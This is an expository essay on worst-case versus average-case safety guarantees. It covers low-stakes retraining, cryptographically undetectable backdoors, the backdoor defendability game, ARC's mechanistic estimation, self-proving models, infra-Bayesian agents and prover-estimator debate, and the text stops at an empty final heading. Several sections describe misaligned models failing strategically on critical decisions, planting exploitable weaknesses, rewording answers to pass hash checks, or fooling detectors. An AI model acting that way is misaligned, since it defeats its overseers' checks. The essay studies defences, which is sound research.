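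A change in the distribution can raise the failure rate sharply even if the model cannot recognise tests. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies every message from one hospital and no others, and the hospital sends 1% of the mail. The filter's error is then 1%. If the hospital merges with others and its share rises to 20%, the error rises to 20%. In general, if no email is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training, a filter with error ε in training has error at most Bε in deployment. No finite B exists if deployment can include emails that had zero probability in training.

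### Retraining and low stakes

Developers can respond to a changing distribution by continuing to train the system while people use it. When spammers change their habits, a spam filter makes more mistakes for a while, but it can learn from corrected labels on the new mail. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when this is enough. In a *low-stakes* situation, no handful of decisions has serious consequences by itself. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training would not be in a low-stakes situation, because retraining would come too late.

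The formal version considers a system that makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at decision t and behaves like an aligned system from then on. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change this value, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before new data can affect the system. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most on the order of

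ρk√T.

The proof idea for k = 1 is to split the total loss into separate decisions. Write yₜ for the system's output and yₜ* for the aligned system's. If the system becomes aligned after decision t, its next output is the aligned one, so Uₜ(yₜ) is the same as the value of giving the aligned output at decision t + 1. When we add up the losses from the individual decisions, the terms in between therefore cancel:

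Σₜ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T).

The right side is the total loss, and the left side is the kind of sum that online training keeps small. If the loss function is convex, ordinary gradient descent keeps that sum to the order of √T for any sequence of inputs. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over sequences, which answers the second premise, but average-case over individual decisions.

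With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the bound on total loss over a million decisions is a million, which is no better than losing the maximum every time. Over a trillion decisions, the bound is a billion, or 0.001 per decision.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this bound isn't proven for them. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold anyway, because any satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. The argument also assumes that we can measure Uₜ, but a decision's consequences may take years to appear.

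If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total at stake and the bound would be useless. Low-stakes alignment therefore identifies a large class of uses to which the fourth premise doesn't apply, but it doesn't refute the premise. Those uses can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards force every big change to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the steps, because retraining corrects only the behaviour that the training signal penalises.

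#### Lowering the stakes

AISI's alignment team agrees that online training is not a complete solution for high-stakes uses, because it won't make a system perfectly honest. They mention a simple remedy, averaging over many outputs so that no single response has any effect by itself. They also ask whether the system could train on candidate actions before anyone carries them out, and whether it could decline to act when its confidence is low. But a system that declines gives no answers on the difficult cases from which its overseers most need to learn.

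Combining several outputs or systems helps only if they fail independently. Suppose an action goes ahead only when three systems approve it, and each one approves a harmful action once in 10,000 cases. All three approve a harmful action once in a trillion cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in 10,000 if the mistakes have the same cause. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of its research agenda, lists establishing independence as an open problem, because evidence from AI systems may appear to come from many sources when it comes from only one.

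### Random and strategic failures

The third premise poses the most serious problem for average-case guarantees. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a day and fails on one in a million of them, or 1,000 a day. Suppose also that 1,000 of the daily decisions are critical, meaning that a failure would be catastrophic. If the failures occur at random, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a day, or about one every three years. If the system chooses where to fail, it can fail on all 1,000 critical decisions every day with the same overall failure rate.

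An outside attacker can make the premise true even if the model has no bad intentions. A spammer who can try 3 million random variations of a message has a 95% chance of hitting a failure that occurs once in a million. A developer needs the same number of tests to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. A spammer who learns from each attempt will usually need far fewer attempts.

The premise holds for a misaligned model only if the model also has an aim that failing would serve, recognises the critical decisions, and has kept its tendency to fail at them throughout training. Learning theory alone does not establish whether trained models will meet these conditions.

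The distinction also suggests a much more modest goal of guaranteeing against deliberate harm instead of every mistake. A system could misjudge many emails and still meet this goal, as long as it never used a mistake to gain an advantage. AISI expects accidental mistakes to be less harmful than intentional ones. In its work on debate, where AI systems argue before a judge, it has asked theorists to show that weaker assumptions are enough to prevent intentional mistakes.

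AISI lists as an open problem another proposal, which is to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases. *Unexploitable search* is a related idea for tasks with many acceptable answers. Suppose 10,000 programs would satisfy a request equally well, and ten of them contain a subtle weakness that the model could exploit later. A random choice has a 0.1% chance of picking one of the ten, but a model with a hidden aim could pick one every time. If the tests check only whether the program satisfies the request, the model's failure rate is zero.

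An unexploitable search method would force the model to choose randomly in the respects that matter. Requiring the answer's *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its text, to have a particular value would not be enough. AISI points out that the model could keep rewording its preferred answer until the hash matched, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average with a ten-bit hash.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

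People in alignment assume the worst for several reasons, and only some of these support a demand for worst-case guarantees. The clearest case for such guarantees is when something is optimizing against us. If a model is searching for a harmful action that its reviewers will miss, the danger depends on whether it can find one, even if only one action in a million would work.

A different argument is that most of the systems training could produce are misaligned. Gradient descent doesn't search for misaligned systems, so the risk depends on how often training leads to one. If half of the possible results were aligned and training were equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of an aligned system would be 50%, whereas an adversary choosing from the same set would always pick a misaligned one. An average-case guarantee could be useful against the risk from training. For example, a theorem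 might establish that 99.9% of training runs produce a system that is safe on every input, which would be an average-case guarantee over training runs but a worst-case one over inputs.

Researchers may also assume the worst to make a solution as general as possible. Cryptographers design systems as if an eavesdropper reads every message, although they don't believe this usually happens. A system that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. Similarly, an alignment researcher might assume that nobody can interpret a model's internal workings, without predicting that this will be the case, to develop a method that doesn't depend on interpretation.

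Many unlikely problems can add up to a large risk. If 100 independent problems each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. This is a good reason to reduce the total risk, including by working on problems that seem far-fetched individually, but not necessarily to prove that each problem is impossible. Plans also tend to go worse than expected, which is a reason to leave a safety margin.

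Some researchers focus on pessimistic scenarios because they think their work will make the most difference there. Suppose the chance of success, p, follows a logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at p = 50% as at p = 99% or p = 1%. This favors preparing for a world somewhat worse than expected if you think success is likely, but a better one if you think failure is likely, so it isn't a general reason to assume the worst.

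The argument for worst-case guarantees thus depends mainly on the first reason, that a model or an attacker is optimizing against us. Where that is plausible, it is not enough to show that a failure is improbable on random inputs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A more serious objection is that worst-case assurance may be computationally infeasible. Sampling can't show that a system is safe on every input, so we would have to inspect the system itself, and cryptography limits what inspection can achieve.

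A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could return a model that is accurate on the bank's test data but approves any application with a secret alteration, such as a small change to the last digits of the loan amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they proved two results:

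- Anyone who controls a model can add a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can find by querying it. Even with access to both the original and the altered model, the algorithm can't find a single input on which they differ.
- For some training methods, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect even with the model's full description and its training data. The proofs cover a method that learns a weighted sum of random features and a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

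A model with such a backdoor is as accurate on typical data as one without it, so it satisfies the same average-case guarantee. But whoever holds the secret key can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a consequence for certifying *robustness*, the property that small changes to an input don't change the answer. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers, those classifiers are indistinguishable from ones in which every input has a small change that reverses the answer. An efficient test that approves the robust classifiers would therefore have to approve the others.

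#### Protection without detection

Some protections remain possible despite these theorems. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with properly random choices. This works when a customer is buying only computing power, but it is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. The customer could also add random noise to each input before classifying it, which can disrupt the secret alteration. But the customer has to know how large the alteration might be, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can make the alteration larger. Further training is also unreliable, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors persist through it.

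Later work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan removes backdoors from some kinds of models without detecting them. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) notes that their theory concerns an attacker who makes a tiny change to a very well-behaved classifier, and asks how to train such a classifier. Known algorithms can efficiently learn some classes of robust rules even in the agnostic setting, but the predictor they output may not be robust. The paper asks whether, for some of these classes, every efficient learner must output a non-robust predictor.

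Which backdoors an attacker can install also depends on the attacker's access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training installs the backdoor, then training is an efficient way to learn the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

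Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a random secret key, both were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

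This makes it less likely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographically hidden trigger, although Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover misalignment that develops without an attacker. The defender also needs representative, correctly labeled examples of triggers. Access to the model's weights doesn't automatically provide these, and there may be no examples of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

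### The defendability game

Goldwasser and colleagues' detection results concern whether a model has a backdoor at all. Christiano and colleagues study the easier task of examining a single input as it arrives and deciding whether it is a trigger. A monitor that could do this reliably would prevent the harm without finding the trigger in advance.

The task is defined as a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know the class C of functions that the model might compute.

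1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function f in C.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in C. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more examples from D. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

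The random trigger x* is essential because the attacker has to choose f before learning it. Suppose the class consists of functions that equal 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that equals 1 on x* and an f* that equals 1 on some other random input. In nearly every case, the defender would then see a function that equals 1 on one random input, together with a different random input, and could not tell whether the function was the original or the backdoored one.

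#### Defence by learning

With unlimited computing time, the answer depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension d, which also governs how much data is needed to learn the class. The defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to dε until it reaches 50%, the same as guessing. The defender can therefore win reliably exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defence works by learning. Suppose a spam filter has 999 word weights and a threshold, so d is 1,000, and it has just let through a suspicious email. A backdoor may affect at most one email in a million.

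1. Draw 200,000 random emails and label them with the suspicious filter. The chance that the backdoor affects even one of these labels is at most 20%.
2. Learn a new rule from this sample and use it to predict the label of the suspicious email.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples, and take a majority vote of the predictions.
4. Reject the email if the vote disagrees with the suspicious filter.

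Christiano and colleagues calculate that this defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. The defence would fail if the backdoor could affect one email in 1,000. The attacker could then concentrate D on 1,000 emails that word-weight filters can label in every possible way and change the label of one, and the backdoored filter would look like any other filter in the class.

The exact version of this defence takes exponential time in general, but an efficient PAC learner can replace the slow step. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. Word-weight filters are one such class, because linear programming can learn them.

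#### Defence by inspecting the computation

For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender rejects inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf.

To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches depth b in the original tree and depth a in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. Reaching both leaves fixes at most a + b bits, so at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs reach them. If the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. An original tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than 0.1% of random inputs to depth 20 or more. The trigger is also random, so b is almost always below 20, which makes a greater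 than 20. Rejecting every input that reaches depth 20 or more therefore gives the right answer over 99.9% of the time, and takes only one evaluation of the tree.

### Between learning and obfuscation

If one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip for polynomial-size circuits, even when the backdoored circuit differs from the original on only one input. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs efficiently, so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

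Efficient defence is thus possible for every efficiently learnable class but impossible for general circuits. Christiano and colleagues also used a table of random functions to construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Most pairs of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender needs to do almost nothing. They extended the example to give the attacker a valid backdoor, but the class is still artificial, and computing its functions requires an outside source of randomness or an exponentially large table. They conjecture that one-way functions would be enough to build a class whose functions can be computed efficiently.

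No one has found a *natural* class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and AISI calls finding one a central theoretical challenge. Decision trees don't settle the question, because no one knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn them from uniformly random examples. Christiano and colleagues propose Boolean formulas as a candidate. Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic results show that formulas are hard to learn, but it is not known whether they are efficiently defendable.

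Such a class would matter for alignment because a defence based on learning may fail against deceptive alignment. If ordinary training produced the deceptive model, training another model on its outputs could reproduce the problem. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which examine how a model computes its answer, as the depth test does for decision trees. A mechanistic defence might detect unusual behaviour in the part of a model that determines whether the model is in training.

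Simple versions of this idea can fail. For Boolean formulas, the defender might look for a logic gate that receives a combination of inputs that is rare on random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It has a backdoor on exactly one input, yet on random data every gate receives each combination at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, so a defence might need to rewrite formulas before checking them.

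The game also differs from deceptive alignment in ways that could make the real problem harder or easier. A deceptive model's triggers would depend on its architecture and training data and needn't be random, so a defence that relies on random triggers might not work. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated circuit in their impossibility proof, although a trained network could be hard to understand for more mundane reasons.

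Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of the training process. In the impossibility proof, a defender who had the original secret key could easily identify the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was produced. AISI asks whether the hardness results would change if a model consisted of a small circuit that calls simpler components, since most encryption requires large circuits.

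## How average-case guarantees could support alignment claims

The argument for worst-case guarantees is strongest when the alternative is an average over inputs, because a model or an attacker may be able to choose the inputs where failures occur. Some researchers respond by averaging over networks instead, or by adding a check that works on every input. Others limit the guarantee to what an agent can learn about its environment, or use an average-case theorem as one part of a larger safety argument.

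### Estimating behaviour from a network's weights

It takes about 1.1 trillion trials to show by testing alone that a failure rate is below one in 365 billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, hopes to estimate such rates from a network's weights. *Competing with Sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and we can tell from the model's structure that the three are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, all three hold together once in 10^18. It would take about 10^18 runs to see even one such case by sampling, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three rates separately.

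ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from how a computation works. The term has no exact definition, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling. In its average-case form, the conjecture is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that, given the same computing time, is at least as accurate as sampling on average over random weights.

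The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, explains the difference with a problem about whole numbers. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. We want the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2^30, which is about 1.07 billion. Suppose we evaluate λ on a million of these numbers, chosen at random, and the results add up to 1,200.

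- The sampling estimate divides 1,200 by the million numbers examined, which gives 0.0012.
- The mechanistic estimate divides 1,200 by 2^30, which gives about 0.000001.

The mechanistic estimate treats λ as zero at every number it hasn't examined. This makes sense if λ is +1 about half the time and its values at different numbers are independent, so that the examined values can't be used to predict the rest. Sampling needs neither assumption, because a random sample is representative of any function. Sampling's typical error here is 0.001, so a result of 0.0012 is compatible with a true average of zero. If both assumptions hold, the mechanistic estimate's typical error is only about 0.00003. But if λ were +1 everywhere, the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.001, while sampling would give the correct answer of 1.

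Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages out to zero. According to ARC, the Riemann hypothesis would imply that its values are independent. The hypothesis does imply the property that matters most here, that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as a sum of coin flips would. It doesn't imply that the values are independent in every other respect.

#### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success is on neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents *cumulant propagation*, a method for estimating a network's average output on Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it. The method approximates statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the averages of its units, and the second-order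 ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from one.

A network with three units can illustrate the steps. The first two units receive independent Gaussian inputs with average 0 and variance 1. Each applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so its output has average 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. The third unit receives twice the first output minus the second, so its input has average 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 4 × 0.341 + 0.341, about 1.70.

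So far everything is exact, but applying ReLU again requires the whole distribution of the third unit's input. If we treat that input as Gaussian, the estimated average output is 0.744, whereas the true value is 0.646. Correcting for the third-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.718, and also correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers it to 0.688. The error is large because the input combines only two terms. In a wide network each unit adds up hundreds of terms, so its input is much closer to Gaussian and a few cumulants are enough.

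If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

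The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimates had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, roughly one in 570,000.

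Developers could also use such estimates in training. If catastrophes are rare enough, ordinary training may never encounter one, so the model gets no signal to avoid them. Training the model to reduce an estimated probability of catastrophe wouldn't require any examples. Wu and colleagues tested the general idea by training a small network to copy a random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

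#### Why trained networks are harder

The main objection is that trained weights are not random. Training selects them for their effects, and in a deceptive model they could combine in ways that the usual approximations miss. ARC's reply starts from the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that if a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely under simple approximations, there is a structural reason. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs. If it behaved like a random rearrangement, it would leave every input unchanged with probability 1/8!, or one in 40,320. For a circuit on many bits, the probability is negligible, so if one does leave every input unchanged, ARC expects to find an explanation, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

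The full matching sampling principle gives the estimator such an explanation as *advice*. Suppose simple approximations predict that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The advice might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the estimator could then find the exact answer by checking all 1,024 settings of those bits. To prevent the advice from just being the answer, Neyman and colleagues require the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The advice also can't be much longer than the list of weights.

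Because cryptographic obfuscation can make finished weights impossible to analyse efficiently, ARC wants to record structure while training creates it. Neyman and colleagues conjecture that a second program could watch the training and write the advice in about the same time as the training takes, which would roughly double the computation required. A developer could then use the advice to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and keep training until the estimate was acceptably low.

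If this worked, it would answer the objection that a model may behave well only during tests, because the estimate wouldn't depend on test behavior. The guarantee would still be an average over the randomness of training and would cover a stated distribution of inputs. ARC proposes to learn that distribution from samples of real data. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, whereas the data hasn't been shaped to do so unless somebody has poisoned it.

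The plan also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a sufficiently capable model might fool it. ARC hopes to notice when an output looks good for an unusual reason, but nobody has stated this idea as a precise conjecture.

Turning structure into advice is the least developed part. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of this, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Neyman and colleagues report partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. They can also estimate what fraction of inputs pass a whole set of random halfspace tests, but they have no solution when the halfspaces are learned, as in a spam filter. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, but the contest is about random networks,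 so even excellent entries may not answer the main objection.

### Models that prove their answers

Someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is right learns little from a model's average accuracy. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, propose *self-proving models*, which learn to prove each answer to a *verifier*. The verifier is a fast program that people write by hand and can analyse mathematically. It may question the model over several rounds, and it must have two properties:

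- **Completeness.** For every question, some prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- **Soundness.** For every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with probability above a small number s, however much computing power the prover has.

A model's *verifiability* is the fraction of questions, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the verifier accepts its answer. This is an average-case quantity, whereas soundness holds for every question. If the verifier has soundness error s, a model with verifiability β is correct at least β − s of the time on that distribution, and the user also learns which answers to trust.

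Checking a proof of each answer addresses strategic failure, which average accuracy can't. A model that fails strategically can only choose which questions to leave unproved. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability 1/2, repeating the check 40 times with fresh randomness reduces this to about one in a trillion. Even with a million attempts, a prover then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

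The earlier version of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), tested the idea on greatest common divisors. A model can prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6 by supplying the multipliers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. A claim of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30. A claim of 3 fails because 84 and 30 are both multiples of 6, so no multipliers can give 3. No wrong answer can pass, so s is zero.

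Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

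The model that learned from answers and proofs alone gave correct answers it could not prove on more than a third of the questions. A user would have to reject those answers, so poor verifiability makes a model less useful but does not make its accepted answers less reliable. Training with rewards also took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training on intermediate steps.

Developers have since widely adopted a version of the reward method for training large language models. But training against a verifier only raises average performance. To get the worst-case guarantee, the user has to run the verifier on each answer.

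The main limitation is that many important claims have no verifier. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, including problems far harder than anything in NP. The usual obstacle is that nobody can define a correct answer. A digital signature can prove that an email came from a hospital, but no program can verify that the recipient would want to read it. Likewise, a verifier can confirm that a program meets a formal specification, but not that a model has no hidden aim, that it has reported its real reasons, or that a research plan won't harm anyone.

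The verifier could be a person or a trained network. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies human reviewers who may make mistakes, and examines whether earlier guarantees limit wrong acceptances for every prover or only on average over tasks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that learn. If a learned verifier is accurate only on average, a capable prover can search for its mistakes, so the original problem returns.

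### Agents with partial models of the world

A verifier also can't determine how well an agent will do in an environment the agent doesn't fully understand. Standard theories of learning to act usually assume that the agent's class of models includes a complete description of its environment. This assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the agent itself. Agnostic learning drops the assumption for prediction, but similar guarantees for agents that act over many steps usually require an infeasible amount of data.

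*Infra-Bayesianism*, a research programme led by Vanessa Kosoy, replaces complete models with partial ones. A partial model assigns each action a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, without specifying which one applies. For example, an email assistant might have a partial model in which asking its user about a message earns an expected reward of at least 0.8, while filing the message without asking earns anything from 0.1 to 0.95, depending on how senders behave. Asking has the better worst case, so under this model the assistant can guarantee an expected reward of at least 0.8 by asking.

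*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets the environment choose any outcome distribution the model allows at each step, in response to everything the agent has done. The agent's *regret* over T steps is T times the value the model guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward. Several partial models may be true at once. If regret grows more slowly than T for every model in the class, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any true model guarantees. If another true model guaranteed 0.9 for filing messages from known senders and asking about the rest, the agent would have to average about 0.9 or more in the long run.

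Like the weak agnostic learner, the agent is required to succeed only if there is something useful to find. The guarantee holds in every environment consistent with a true model, but it covers only the agent's average performance over time. If regret after T steps is proportional to √T, then, ignoring constants, the average shortfall per step is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

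#### Finding an efficient learner

Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm is not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case that an agent can learn in polynomial time. In this case, actions and outcomes are points inside balls, and the reward is a linear function of the two. Each partial model is a set of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome.

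For each action, the simpler of their two algorithms keeps a region of average outcomes it treats as possible. It chooses the action with the best worst case in that region and repeats it n times. If the average outcome lies outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement can waste up to n steps, but only about log n enlargements can occur. When the region isn't enlarged, the reward falls short by at most about 1/√n per step, which is the noise in an average of n outcomes. The total regret over T steps is therefore about n + T/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Setting n = T^(2/3) keeps this low. For a million steps, this gives blocks of 10,000 steps and a regret of about 20,000, ignoring constants.

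Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm reduces regret to about √T, or 1,000 in the same example. No algorithm can do much better, because the learning problem includes a standard problem with a known lower bound of that order. Several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard, so efficient learning may not extend far beyond it.

#### What the guarantee assumes about the world

The alignment researchers Abram Demski and Rohin Shah debated whether theory of this kind is relevant to real systems. Shah complained that existing theory didn't explain why neural networks generalize. A network that can learn to recognize handwritten digits can also memorize the same images with random labels, in which case it learns nothing useful about new images. Any explanation must therefore assume something about the data, and Shah thought theorists were reluctant to make such assumptions.

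Demski replied that infra-Bayesianism does assume that some partial model is both true and useful. We can predict that a hot stove will burn us without modelling its atoms, because simple rules hold at large scales as well as small ones. A world where nobody could predict anything without simulating every particle would violate the assumption. Demski answered the objection that some partial model must fit any world by saying that a model is "useful" only if it guarantees a reward worth having.

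Shah found this assumption reasonable and agreed that the theory might eventually help, but thought the existing work had made little progress towards claims about real systems. Demski argued only that a learning guarantee could address some alignment concern under plausible assumptions, not that the resulting agents would compete with neural networks. Shah saw worst-case guarantees, meaning acceptable behaviour on all inputs, as a goal to work towards, but expected researchers to settle in practice for acceptable behaviour on inputs that are reasonably likely to occur.

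#### How much the guarantee promises

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the guarantees researchers can currently prove are "pretty weak", although better than those of the classical theory. Each guarantee only sets a minimum value. If a true model guarantees the email assistant 0.8, but senders are cooperative enough that it could earn 0.95, the assistant can lose 0.15 to needless mistakes and still meet the guarantee.

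The essay shows how this could let an agent keep a bad habit. Suppose a bad event causes a loss of 10, and the agent habitually makes an additional mistake, with a loss of 1, whenever bad events follow a certain pattern. The guarantee rules out the habit only if a worst-case environment would exploit it.

If the pattern is a bad event on every second step, an environment that could cause a bad event on every step would give up 5 per step on average to gain 1 by producing the pattern. It would never do this, so the agent's habit does not affect the guarantee. But if an actual environment produces the pattern, the agent makes the mistake every time.

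Suppose that bad events occur exactly on the step numbers not divisible by any square above 1, which are about 60.8% of all steps. A partial model might rule out bad events on multiples of 4 or 9 and leave the other 66.7% of steps open. A worst-case environment could then exploit the habit by giving up bad events on only 5.9% of steps, so that it loses 0.59 per step and gains 1. An agent with low regret under this model therefore can't have the habit, even though the model only partly describes the pattern. It is still unknown whether a manageable class of partial models could rule out such habits in most environments that an agent would actually meet.

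The guarantee also excludes *traps*, which are actions with permanent consequences. Suppose one of two buttons leads to the best outcome forever and the other to the worst, and the agent can't know which is which before pressing one. No agent can have low regret in both possible worlds. According to the essay, neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how to handle traps. This is a serious gap for alignment, because people want worst-case guarantees largely to prevent failures that nobody can undo.

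### Debate as part of a safety case

An infra-Bayesian agent can calculate its reward from what it observes. But for many tasks we want AI systems to do, people can't tell how good an answer is, so they can't provide a reliable reward. Debate is one proposed solution. In its recursive form, one AI system splits a claim into smaller claims and another picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

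A dishonest debater can defeat this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number x that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly test this and see that it's false, but Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which.

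In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob instead gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, so Bob gives each claim a 90% chance. Alice will most likely pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. So she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

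However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning a random 10 of the 40 removes the majority, and each positive study then has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all 100 of its steps to be correct, an error in one random step breaks it, so ρ is 100.

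#### What the theorem guarantees

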